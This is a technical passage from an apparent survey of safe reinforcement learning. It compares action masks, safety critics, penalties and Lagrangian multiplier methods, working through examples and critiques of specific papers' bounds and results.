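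SQRL's results fit this pattern. It first trains where failures are tolerable, then masks actions in a new task. A simulated four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often without the mask. When a robot hand rotated a cube, SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the unmasked agent performed the task better. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the masked policy in the cube task as overly cautious.

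### A margin for bounded errors

Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, show how a stricter threshold can absorb a known critic error. Suppose the learned Q_h is never more than ε away from the true Q*_h at any pair the gate checks. If the gate accepts only actions with Q_h ≤ −ε, then

Q*_h ≤ Q_h + ε ≤ −ε + ε = 0

and every accepted action is safe. The same argument covers states: if any sampled action has an estimate of −ε or less, that action is safe and the state is feasible. With a threshold of zero, false-safe errors occur only where the true value is between 0 and ε.

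The margin makes false-unsafe errors more common. A safe action with a true value above −2ε can have an estimate above −ε, so the gate may reject it. If h measures distance and ε is 0.3 metres, the gate may reject actions that keep up to 0.6 metres of spare room, which could keep the robot out of a corridor it could safely use.

A margin can also leave a feasible state with no accepted action. With ε = 0.3, suppose an action with a true value of −0.1 has an estimate of −0.35, so it passes. This action leads to a state where the best action also has a true value of −0.1 but an estimate of 0.1, and the gate rejects every action. Choosing the action with the lowest estimate is a sensible fallback, but its true value could be as high as 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

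Li and colleagues ran their experiments with no margin and acknowledge that their result assumes the error bound without establishing it. The bound would also have to include the discounting error, which for the drone approaches 6 long before the fall. A margin of 6 would reject every flight at that height, including safe ones.

Gate errors are measured by coverage, the share of starting states predicted safe, and the false-safe rate, the share of those states from which the agent then violates the constraint. The two should be read together because a method can lower its false-safe rate just by predicting fewer states safe. Both depend on the actor as well as the gate, because a state counts as safe only if the agent's own policy stays safe from there. A feasible state therefore counts as unsafe if the policy violates the constraint from it.

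FAITH combines a margin with a built-in fallback. It trains a network to replace a proposed action a with a′ by minimising

‖ a′ − a ‖² + λ · max( 0, Q_h(s, a′) + δ )

where δ is the margin and λ is a large weight. If no action passes, an exact minimiser has a predicted worst violation within D² / λ of the lowest possible, where D is the largest distance between two actions. This is because switching to the safest action would raise the first term by at most D². With D = 2 and λ = 100, the gap is at most 0.04.

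The task policy trains on the task reward alone, with the filter in place. On a simulated 29-joint humanoid that had to walk while avoiding a protected region, FAITH achieved a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. When a strong push made it impossible to both balance and stay clear of a person, the robot learned to fall away from the person.

### When the gate depends on the policy

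Q_c and Q_f describe what happens if the agent follows a particular policy after the action. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a critic trained on all past behaviour, including random early behaviour, can rate even a careful action as dangerous because reckless ones followed it. They therefore train the critic on the masked policy's behaviour. The gate and the policy then depend on each other, as in the lane-change example.

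This loop can prevent the agent from settling on a policy. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between walking slowly, which carries no risk, and walking fast, which earns a higher reward but has a 4% chance of a fall per step. The threshold is 0.05, γ is 0.99, and the critic is exact for the current policy in each round.

| Current policy | Risk of slow step | Risk of fast step | Accepted | Next policy |
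|---|---|---|---|---|
| always slow | 0 | 0.04 | both | always fast |
| always fast | 0.79 | 0.80 | neither | always slow, as the least risky |

The policy alternates forever. One fast step is acceptable if slow steps follow, but the gate cannot enforce that condition.

Freezing the critic stops the cycle, but the resulting policy can still be unsafe. SQRL uses its frozen, pre-trained critic to filter the actions of new policies in the target task. If the critic estimates risk under the slow policy, it rates every fast step at 0.04, but a robot that always walks fast has an 87% chance of falling within 50 steps. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted risk stays within the threshold only for the policy whose risk the critic estimates. They also assume that any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold. This assumption excludes the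 example, but the same problem arises if a fast step instead has a 4% chance of putting the robot on ice, where it will almost certainly fall one step later.

A threshold of zero avoids this build-up of risk in a deterministic system. If an action has no future violation under the safest continuation, it leads to a state with another such action, and so on. A reachability critic also does not depend on the current policy, because it always evaluates actions under the safest continuation.

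*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) keeps the gate tied to the current policy but restricts how the policy can change. It defines a policy's feasible region as the states from which that policy never violates the constraint. This region usually starts small, because an untrained policy acts randomly, and grows during training towards the optimal policy's feasible region (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*).

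Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the reward values of the current policy.
2. Compute a function F that is zero inside the policy's feasible region and positive outside. One option is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps before the first violation. It satisfies F(s) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · F(s′), where c is 1 for a violation. This is SQRL's equation without randomness.
3. Update the policy. Inside the region, choose the action with the highest reward value among those that lead to another state in the region. Outside it, choose the action that leads to the lowest F.

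The region cannot shrink, because the new policy never leaves it when it starts inside. It can grow, as in a corridor with cells 0 to 3 and a pit after cell 3. The current policy stays in cell 0 but walks right from the other cells. With γ = 0.9, F is 0, 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9 in the four cells and 1 in the pit. From each of cells 1 to 3, moving left leads to a lower F than moving right, so the new policy moves left. After one round, the whole corridor is in the feasible region.

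In finite deterministic problems, the largest gap between F and its best possible value is multiplied by at most γ in each round, on average. The reward values approach or exceed the best achievable within the initial region at the same rate. As the region grows, the same argument applies from any later policy.

The neural-network version uses a threshold of 0.1 instead of zero. With γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain but at least 230 steps away would pass. Yang and colleagues argue that this threshold is valid if avoiding violations for long enough makes it possible to avoid them forever. Their algorithm had no violations in four standard control tasks when they tested it from a grid of feasible starting states.

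### Action-conditioned risk gating

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, combine a hard gate, a soft one and a penalty. Their main application is insulin dosing, where the controller sees glucose readings but not how much of a meal the body has yet to absorb. It summarises the last W observations and actions in a proxy state o and learns the near-term risk ρ(o, a) of each dose. It also trains five reward critics, whose highest and lowest estimates are Q⁺ and Q⁻, and combines them as

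Q_gate(o, a) = (1 − ρ) · Q⁺(o, a) + ρ · Q⁻(o, a)

The controller picks the action with the highest Q_gate among those with a risk of at most 0.25. If no action meets that limit, it picks the least risky one. The critics train on the reward r − λρ, so the method also penalises risk.

Among accepted actions, the soft gate often favours those whose values are most uncertain, although Liu and colleagues call its mixture of critic estimates conservative. Every accepted action has ρ ≤ 0.25, so at least 75% of the weight goes to the highest critic estimate. If the five estimates are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10 and ρ is 0.25, Q_gate is 8.5, well above their average of 6.4. When the critics' estimates are equal, the level of risk has no effect on Q_gate.

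#### The error bound

The theory analyses a restricted maximum with a penalty, and not the mixture itself. With τ as the risk limit, the update replaces Q(o, a) with

E( r ) − λ · ( ρ(o, a) − τ ) + γ · E( max over a′ with ρ(o′, a′) ≤ τ of Q(o′, a′) )

Liu and colleagues compare its fixed point Q̃ with an ideal Q* that uses the full history, the true risks and no penalty. They claim that the largest difference is at most

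K · κᵂ / (1 − γ)² + | λ − λ* | / (1 − γ) + λ* · O(1/√n) / (1 − γ)

The first term is the loss from ignoring observations older than W steps. In that term, K is a constant and κ < 1 describes how quickly old information stops mattering. The second term comes from using λ instead of the optimal multiplier λ*, and the third comes from estimating risk with n samples.

The proof has two gaps. First, it treats the ideal update as if it also contained a penalty, with multiplier λ*. Suppose an agent chooses forever between A, which gives a reward of 1 with a risk of 0.5, and B, which gives a reward of 0 with no risk. Let τ be 0.25, and assume a violation has no later effects. Here λ* is 2, because each extra unit of risk adds 2 units of reward. Only B passes the gate, so its ideal value is 0. With λ = 2, exact risks and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalised update adds 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 per step and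 values B at 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. The error is therefore 5, although the claimed bound is zero.

Second, the proof ignores that the estimated and true safe sets can differ. As in the warehouse example, a tiny error in the estimated risk can change the next value by a large amount. A correct bound would need an extra condition, such as a minimum distance between every action's risk and the threshold.

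If the five critics' errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all five overestimate Q̃ or all five underestimate it is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%. The actual chance is probably higher, because critics trained on the same data are unlikely to have independent errors.

#### Glucose and navigation results

Liu and colleagues tested the controller for 14 days on simulated patients. PID is a classical feedback controller, Safe-PPO is a safety-oriented version of PPO, and the belief planner tracks probabilities for the hidden state. Each cell gives the percentages of time that glucose was in the target range, below 70 mg/dL and above 180 mg/dL.

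| Controller | Adults: in range / low / high | Adolescents: in range / low / high |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 80.4 / 9.7 / 10.0 | 66.6 / 20.3 / 13.1 |
| PPO | 77.3 / 2.2 / 20.5 | 65.7 / 13.8 / 20.5 |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0 / 1.9 / 22.1 | 66.3 / 13.3 / 20.4 |
| Belief planner | 74.4 / 11.6 / 14.0 | 56.9 / 10.0 / 33.1 |
| Risk gating | 82.0 / 4.2 / 13.8 | 71.6 / 11.2 / 17.2 |

Risk gating kept glucose in range for longest in both groups and took about a tenth of the belief planner's computing time. But adults spent about twice as long with low glucose as under ordinary PPO, and low glucose is the danger the theoretical risk model describes. A rule-based teacher also guided the controller at the start of training, and hard-coded rules withheld insulin when glucose was low or falling, so the learned gate produced only part of the benefit.

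Predicted risk closely matched realised risk, with a correlation of 0.998 and agreement about the threshold on 98.12% of steps. Nearly all the threshold errors were in the dangerous direction. Predicted risk exceeded the threshold on 47.60% of steps and realised risk on 49.27%. Together with the agreement rate, these figures imply that about 1.8% of all steps were false-safe and only 0.1% false-unsafe. Realised risk is calculated by applying the controller's own risk formula to the next glucose reading, so this comparison can't show whether the formula measures danger well.

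Liu and colleagues report that risk gating had the best ratio of reward to cost in two simulated navigation tasks. In the first, it earned a reward of 5.4 with a cost of 37, compared with 11.4 and 110 for PPO. In the second, it earned 10.9 with a cost of 106, compared with 25.2 and 278. The cost reductions are substantial, but a ratio doesn't show whether a policy meets a cost limit. Risk gating's costs were 1.5 and 4.3 times the reference cost of 25 that the paper uses for normalisation.

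These results don't isolate the effect of the gate, because the agent still received a penalty for actual cost when Liu and colleagues set the penalty on predicted risk to zero. The agent's cost in that setting was relatively high. Other penalty weights changed reward and cost without a steady trend.

### The price of finding the mask by trial

A gate that keeps uncertain actions available will make mistakes. Reboul and colleagues work out how many when the mask depends on the sign of a linear score. The score is a weighted sum of the state-action pair's d known features, with unknown weights. Trying an action reveals its exact score, and an invalid action ends the episode's rewards.

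If the agent observes exact scores, it can calculate some actions' scores without trying them. For example, if one action's features are the average of two others', its score is the average of their scores. An agent that never takes an action it already knows is a mistake therefore learns something new about the weights from each mistake, so it makes at most d mistakes.

Reboul and colleagues measure the price as regret, the total expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows the mask. With T episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, their optimistic algorithm assumes the most favourable mask that fits the observations. Its regret is at most

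H · min(T, d)

if the untested pairs span all d dimensions. They also construct problems where every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least

(H / 4) · min(T, d − 1)

For H = 10, d = 16 and many episodes, these bounds are 160 and 37.5. If no two pairs share features, d is the number of untested pairs, and the agent may have to test each one separately.

If the agent also has to learn the rewards and transitions, Reboul and colleagues show that the regret is at most the usual bound for that problem plus

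H · ( min(T, d) + √( (T / 2) · ln(2 / δ) ) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. This assumes that the usual bound still holds while the agent is learning the mask. The costs add up instead of multiplying, but the extra term still grows with the number of episodes. For H = 10, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root contributes about 1,360, much more than the 160 from the mask itself.

The optimistic algorithm can be wasteful because it doesn't search for states where testing loses little reward. In one example, one of the first actions gives a total reward of H, some are invalid, and the rest lead to a long chain of safe rewards. At the end of the chain, the agent can test the same features and still collect H − 2. The optimistic algorithm keeps testing untried actions at the start, where a mistake loses H, while a planning algorithm finds the chain and then loses only 2 per test. The planning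 algorithm's regret bound multiplies each newly learned dimension by a factor that reflects the smallest loss needed to reach an informative test, instead of always using H.

In 1,000 random problems, both algorithms had much lower regret when they started with knowledge of a similar earlier mask, and planning did better than optimism except in those with the fewest dimensions.

For physical safety, the number of mistakes matters more than the lost reward. Testing sixteen invalid designs in a simulator may be acceptable to learn a complete mask, but sixteen crashes probably aren't. The count of sixteen also depends on the scores being noiseless. If they were noisy, the agent would have to repeat some tests, including dangerous ones, before it could rule out an action.

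## How penalties and Lagrange multipliers change the learned values

Unlike a gate, a penalty lets every action into the target and changes the reward instead.

### What a critic learns from penalised rewards

For any given policy, a critic trained on r − λc learns Q_r − λQ_c. To see why, multiply the cost critic's equation by λ and subtract it from the reward critic's:

Q_r − λQ_c = E( r − λc + γ · ( Q_r(s′, a′) − λQ_c(s′, a′) ) )

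This is the equation for a critic trained on the penalised reward, and it has only one solution. The argument holds only if λ is constant. Q-learning on the penalised reward learns the same difference for whichever policy is best at that λ.

The combined critic no longer separates reward from expected future cost. In the warehouse example, the loading bay has a reward value of 10 and a future cost of 2, while the way round has a reward value of 6 and no future cost. With λ = 2, the critic assigns 6 to both. A designer can't tell from that number whether either option meets a cost limit, or what its value would be at another λ.

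Large penalties also make the targets noisy. If a step causes a violation with probability p, independently of the rest of the target, the penalty adds λ²p(1 − p) to the target's variance. Suppose two routes each have a 1% risk and rewards of 5 and 6. With λ = 100, the agent needs about 800 samples of each route before the difference of 1 is twice its standard error, and with λ = 1,000 it needs about 80,000. Separate critics keep this noise out of Q_r, but λ still multiplies every error in Q_c when the agent combines them.

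A common precaution is to divide the penalised objective by 1 + λ, as the code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* documentation does. *CSPO* (2026) explains that this limits the size of the policy gradient while preserving its direction. However, it shrinks the difference between the two routes and the noise by the same factor, so the agent needs just as many samples to tell the routes apart.

### How large a penalty has to be

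A one-off penalty P for a violation that ends the episode does the same job as a low value f for masked actions, with P = −f. The earlier condition on f, for an agent that can earn up to r_max for H steps before the violation, therefore becomes

P > ( (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max ) / (1 − γ)

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, by Thomas, Luo and Ma, spreads the penalty over all later steps as a charge C, so its condition omits the division by 1 − γ. H is the longest time that can pass between the point of no return and the violation. With rewards between 0 and 1, the one-off penalty must exceed these values:

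| Steps before violation | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.7 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 1,930 | 65.3 |
| 100 | 376,000 | 173 |

Discounting shrinks a distant penalty, so an agent that discounts heavily needs a far larger one. Negative rewards also raise the required penalty because they make ending the episode early attractive. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, the required penalty for 10 steps and γ = 0.99 rises from 10.6 to 110.6.

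Thomas, Luo and Ma recompute the penalty C during training from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far, and train partly on short imagined trajectories from a learned model. Their safety theorem covers a cautious version, in which the model predicts a set of next states that always includes the true one and the target uses the worst of them. In practice they average over several models, because using the worst case limited exploration. When they fixed C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations, but reward grew more slowly.

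Choosing C is harder when outcomes are random. The same paper's appendix defines an action as unsafe if its risk of an eventual violation is at least p under every policy, and assumes that such an action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. The resulting bound on C divides by qγᴴ − p. The appendix notes that q cannot exceed p, which makes this denominator negative, so no positive C meets the condition unless all rewards are negative.

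A penalty lowers an action's value in proportion to its risk, with no threshold. If one action has a 9% risk and another has a 10% risk but earns 5 more, the penalty must exceed 500 for the safer action to have the higher value. With risks of 9.9% and 10%, it must exceed 5,000. The bound works if there is a gap in risk between safe and unsafe actions. If safe actions have a risk below 1% and unsafe ones cause a violation within 10 steps at least 90% of the time, the bound is C > 0.23 for γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, about twice the value without randomness.

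*ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty that makes an optimal policy minimise the probability of reaching unsafe states, and estimates that penalty during training from the agent's value estimates. The designer doesn't have to guess the penalty, but minimising risk is a stricter goal than keeping it below a limit. An agent that minimises risk would accept a very long detour to reduce its risk from 0.2% to 0.1%.

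A penalty can therefore also be too large. *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards* (Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens, 2021) gives an example with three paths through a grid, where each step gives a reward of -1 and some tiles can end the episode in an unsafe state. All three paths satisfy the very loose safety constraint. The table shows their expected returns for different rewards on entering the unsafe state.

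| Unsafe reward | Direct path | Middle path | Long detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3.8 | −8 |
| −10 | −11.75 | −4.8 | −8 |
| −100 | −90.5 | −13.8 | −8 |

The returns imply risks of 87.5%, 10% and zero. The middle path, which Van Havermaet and colleagues consider correct, is best for any penalty between about 1 and 42. That range is wide, but its ends depend on the risks and lengths of the paths, which the designer doesn't know before training. The example also shows that the unsafe reward can still do harm under a constraint, because the reward acts as a penalty on top of whatever the constraint adds.

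No fixed penalty is large enough for every reward function. Balogh (2026) notes in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* that a fixed penalty can suffice when the agent's own values are bounded, whereas a veto on unsafe actions works however large those values become.

### The saddle point and the duality gap

The Lagrangian method searches for the penalty and the policy together:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of J_r(π) − λ · ( J_c(π) − l )

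J_r and J_c are the policy's expected total reward and cost, and l is the limit on J_c. The policy maximises the penalised reward, while λ rises when J_c is above l and falls when it is below, as in the update rule of Girstl and colleagues. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation. At the solution, λ equals the extra reward that raising l by one unit would allow.

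The answer to this problem is never lower than the best reward within the limit, and the difference between the two is called the duality gap. Girstl and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Paternain and colleagues that the gap is zero for constrained Markov decision processes. The gap is zero because the constrained problem can be written as a linear program. Expected reward and cost are linear in the discounted share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair, and the achievable shares form a convex set.

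The result depends on allowing random policies. With a cost limit of 1, the warehouse robot can cut across half the time, earning 8 on average at an average cost of exactly 1. The Lagrangian problem also gives 8, at λ = 2. If the robot must always take the same route, only the way round is within the limit. That route earns 6, so the gap from the Lagrangian value is 2.

With infinitely many states or actions, the standard proof also requires a policy that stays strictly below the cost limit. Without one, there may be no finite λ that solves the problem. Suppose a car that exceeds the speed limit by v earns a reward of v and incurs an expected cost of v², and the cost limit is zero. The penalised reward v − λv² is highest at v = 1 / (2λ), so the car speeds at every finite λ.

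Training can still end with a bad policy when the gap is zero. At λ = 2, the robot's two routes are tied, so always cutting across scores as well as the correct mixture. If λ is 1.95, the robot cuts across and exceeds the limit by 1. With a step size of 0.1, λ rises to 2.05, the robot goes round, and λ falls back to 1.95. The average cost over many episodes is 1, equal to the limit, but neither policy solves the problem.

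Penalising only the cost above the limit removes the tie. In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) maximise Q_r − κ · max(0, Q_c − δ), where δ is the cost limit in each state. They show that this gives the Lagrangian solution if κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier in any state. If the same penalty is applied to the robot's average cost with a limit of 1, any κ above 2 makes the half-and-half mixture the single best choice, so the designer only has to choose a number above the multiplier instead of finding its exact value. But this penalty needs a separate cost critic, because the agent can't compute the excess of an expected total from one step's cost. Zhang and colleagues use κ = 5 in every task and acknowledge that the largest multiplier is intractable to estimate and may tend to infinity in critically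 dangerous states.

### A target that moves with the multiplier

Changing λ changes the value that a combined critic has to learn. Suppose λ moves by Δ before every sweep through a table of values and the largest cost value is D. Each change moves the correct values by up to ΔD, and the sweep then shrinks the error by a factor of γ. The error can therefore settle as high as γΔD / (1 − γ). With Δ = 0.01 and D = 2, this limit is 0.18 for γ = 0.9 and 1.98 for γ = 0.99. For this reason, convergence proofs require λ to change much more slowly than the critic and the policy.

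Separate critics avoid part of the problem. If λ jumps from 1 to 3, a robot with separate critics immediately values the loading bay at 10 − 3 × 2 = 4 and goes round. A robot with a combined critic still uses the old value of 8 and cuts across until further updates correct it. Both designs need more updates to learn the new policy's values at earlier states, because their critics have been evaluating a policy that cut across.

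Girstl and colleagues compared a combined critic with SafeDSR, a method that learns the expected future features of each state and action once and derives both reward and cost from them. The agent had to cross a maze with a cost budget of 5. After 500,000 steps, both methods reached the goal safely in about 70% of episodes in a one-room maze. SafeDSR exceeded 60% with two rooms and 30% with three. The combined critic did much worse in these larger mazes, although it improved a lot in the two-room maze with more training. The methods also differ in how they represent values, so separating reward from cost may not explain the whole gap in performance.

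### Oscillation and PID control

Costs can oscillate even if the critic is perfect, because λ responds to past violations and the policy takes time to respond to λ. Suppose the cost limit is 5 and the correct multiplier is 4. After each episode, λ rises by half the violation, and the policy's cost then falls by the amount by which λ exceeds 4. Likewise, λ falls when the cost is below the limit, and the cost rises when λ is below 4. Training starts with λ at 4 and a policy whose cost is 9.

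| Episode | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, ordinary update | 9 | 7 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| Cost, with proportional term | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

In the first row, λ keeps rising until the cost falls below the limit, and by then λ is too high. The policy becomes too cautious, λ falls too far, and the cycle continues indefinitely.

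Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the ordinary update as integral control, which responds only to the accumulated error. They added the two other terms of a standard PID controller:

λ = max( 0, K_P · violation + K_I · accumulated violation + K_D · recent rise in cost )

The proportional term raises λ as soon as a violation occurs and removes the increase as soon as the violation ends. This damps the cycle in the second row of the table, where K_P and K_I are both 0.5. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit.

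PID control worked well for Stooke and colleagues in the Safety Gym benchmark, but later results are mixed. In the one-room maze of Girstl and colleagues, PID methods reached the goal safely in over 80% of episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference from the ordinary update after considerable tuning. In its car navigation task, PID control lowered the average cost from 16.7 to 13.7 but raised the 99th percentile from 64 to 83. *LOCU* (2026) describes the behaviour of λ as still sensitive to the PID coefficients. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, replace PID with a controller that estimates and cancels disturbances, and report 74% fewer violations in the best case.

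### Fixed and learned multipliers compared

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison. Its expanded version covers four navigation tasks and four in which a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers λ between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds and 35 million steps per run. They plotted final cost against λ, smoothed the curve, and chose the λ where it crossed the cost limit as the best fixed multiplier. They then compared this multiplier with the ordinary multiplier update and PID control at two cost limits per task. The whole study took 2,480 runs.

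The table counts the 16 combinations of task and limit. A method is best if it has the highest average return among those whose average cost is within the limit.

| Multiplier | Best | Average cost over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed value | 2 | 7 |
| Ordinary update | 7 | 4 |
| PID control | 6 | 7 |

In the remaining combination, all three methods exceeded the limit. No method was consistently best, and the best method for a given task often changed with the limit. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing at several limits. They also ask whether to train with a stricter limit than the one that matters, because individual runs often exceed a limit that is met on average.

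The fixed multipliers' poor results don't show that constant penalties are bad. The cost could be far from the limit (it averaged 4.8 in one navigation task with a limit of 25), which Spoor and colleagues attribute partly to smoothing. A tie like the warehouse robot's might contribute, since a small change in λ can then change the cost a lot. The penalty per unit of cost also changed during training, even with λ fixed, because the algorithm rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient in every run. With exact gradients, the two terms could cancel only at λ = 1, unless the reward gradient was zero.

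The PID result is also limited, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one set of coefficients and left out the derivative term (K_D = 0).

### Charging before the limit

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, replace the learned multiplier with a barrier that raises the price as the policy approaches the limit. If g is the expected cost minus the limit, the implied multiplier is

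λ = 1 / (τ · |g|) if g ≤ −1/τ², and τ otherwise

With τ = 10, the penalty weight is 0.1 when the policy is 1 unit below the limit, 1 when it is 0.1 below, and 10 once it is within 0.01 of the limit or over it.

In the warehouse, the correct multiplier is 2, which this barrier reaches when the cost is 0.05 below the limit. The robot settles at a cost of 0.95 and a reward of 7.9, which is 0.1 below the best policy's. This loss matches the bound of Yang and colleagues, which is 1/τ per constraint plus a term for the exploration bonus in their method. But the multiplier can never exceed τ, so with τ = 1 it is too low to deter the robot, which always cuts across at a cost of 2.

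Yang and colleagues say that an ordinary Lagrangian method applies no penalty while the constraint is satisfied. This is not generally correct, because λ stays positive for some time after a violation, and at the solution it is normally positive whenever the limit restricts the policy. They also state that, for any initial policy, their method's cumulative violations are lower than a Lagrangian method's by an amount that grows without bound. That can't be true in general, since both totals are zero if no policy can exceed the limit.

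### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier applies the same penalty weight in every state, but a state-wise constraint may need a high weight near a hazard and none elsewhere. Some methods therefore train a network that outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why such networks oscillate even more than single multipliers. Raising the multiplier near a hazard also raises it in similar but safe states, and when the agent stops visiting a dangerous state, the network can lose the multiplier it learned there.

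Their method, ALaM, adds a quadratic penalty. If F(s) is the expected future cost in a state minus the allowed amount, the policy faces a price of

max( 0, λ(s) + ρ · F(s) )

With λ = 2, ρ = 5 and F = 0.4, the effective multiplier λ + ρF is already 4 before the multiplier network changes. The same formula then gives the network's training target. The ρF term acts like the proportional term of a PID controller, applied separately in each state.

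ALaM allows a future cost of 0.1 instead of zero. Costs are never negative, so with an allowance of zero, F could never be negative and the multipliers could only rise. The allowance lets them fall, but slowly. At the maximum ρ of 5, a target can be at most 0.5 below the current multiplier, whereas a future cost of 10 puts the target 49.5 above it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that the policies approach an optimal one. The proof assumes that the expected reward is a concave function of the policy and that the cost in every state is a convex function of it. Neither assumption holds in most control problems. The usual workaround is to optimize over occupancy measures, the shares of time a policy spends on each state-action pair, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to extend to state-wise constraints.

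The ALaM paper attributes much of the method's stability to training the network by regression instead of gradient ascent. But the loss as printed recomputes its target from the current network at every step, so its gradient is −2ρF · ∇λ, which gives the same update direction as gradient ascent wherever the target is positive. The two methods differ only if the target stays frozen during the five gradient steps of each round, as it presumably does in the code, since the gradient-ascent version oscillated more in the paper's experiments.

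A network may not always be necessary to represent the multiplier. *EigenSafe* (2025) notes that its multiplier should in theory depend on the state and action, but found that a single number grew large enough during training to enforce the constraints.

### Errors in the cost critic

A learned multiplier can correct some errors in Q_c if it is updated from the costs measured in real episodes. Suppose the robot's cost limit is still 1. If the critic estimates every action's cost at half its true value, λ settles at 4 instead of 2, so the penalty on the loading bay is unchanged. If the critic assigns zero cost to the loading bay, λ rises without limit and the robot still crosses it.

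The outcome is different when λ is updated from the critic's cost estimate, as in ALaM and in offline training, where there are no new episodes to measure. If the critic estimates the loading bay's cost at 0.9, the constraint appears satisfied, so λ falls to zero and the robot always cuts across the bay at a true cost of 2.

As with a gate, choosing among many actions tends to favor those whose cost is underestimated. Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 1, and the critic independently estimates each cost as 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The chance that at least one estimate is 0.5 is 99.9%. To counter this, ALaM uses the larger of two cost estimates, which lowers the chance to 94% if the two critics' errors are independent. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) lists biased value estimates as a weakness of off-policy Lagrangian methods, and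 *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions CAL, a method that calibrates the cost critic.

For a fixed λ, small errors in the cost estimate have small effects on the learned values. With a gate and a limit of 1.95, underestimating the loading bay's cost by 0.05 raised the target for rolling forward by 3.6. With a penalty of λ = 2, the same error raises it by only 0.9 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.09. The robot's behaviour can still change abruptly, because an error of 0.05 is enough to break the tie between the two routes and send the robot across the loading bay every time.

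## When a mask and a penalty lead to the same policy

Whether a mask and a penalty lead to the same policy depends mainly on the constraint. They do if the constraint must hold at every step, the agent can always satisfy it, and the penalty is large enough. They generally lead to different policies if the constraint is a budget that allows some unsafe transitions.

### State-wise constraints

In a deterministic system with a known safe set, an action in a feasible state is safe if it causes no violation and leads to another feasible state. If the penalty is large enough to make each unsafe action in a feasible state worth less than the best safe action there, the ordinary maximum over all actions always picks a safe action. Safe actions incur no penalty, so their values satisfy the same equation as under the restricted maximum. The contraction proof shows that this equation has only one solution,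 so the two methods give every safe action the same value and choose the same policy.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that a finite penalty can lead to the same policy as a mask if rewards are bounded and every infeasible state leads to a violation within a fixed time. Any larger penalty works too. For a single decision, Balogh gives the exact threshold. The penalty must exceed 2M if the agent's own values can lie anywhere between −M and M. *VAM* (2026), a chess case study of action masks, obtains the hard mask as the limit of an infinite penalty. With bounded rewards, however, a finite penalty is enough for an agent that always takes the highest-valued action.

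The fork example shows where the values differ. Going down earns 2. Going up leads to a second fork, where a safe action earns 1 and an unsafe one earns 3.

| Method | Unsafe action | Safe action | Going up | Going down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Penalty of 5 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Restricted maximum | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With a penalty of 1.5, the agent correctly goes down, but an agent that started at the second fork would take the unsafe action. Once the penalty exceeds 2, the two methods give the same value to every action except the unsafe one, whose value keeps falling as the penalty grows but stays at 3 with the mask.

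If the penalty is large enough, every feasible state is worth more than every infeasible one, so a threshold on the penalised values recovers the safe set. The masked critic lacks this information, and the agent still needs the mask after training. But a neural network may poorly approximate the sharp drop in value at the edge of the safe set, and its errors there can spread to the values of safe states. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still suffices with neural networks.

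The required penalty also depends on the reward, whereas the safe set stays the same for every task. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the satellite was rewarded only for reaching the target orbit, any positive penalty worked. Rewarding the right altitude regardless of speed raised the required penalty to 111, and subtracting reward for high speed and thrust raised it to 136.

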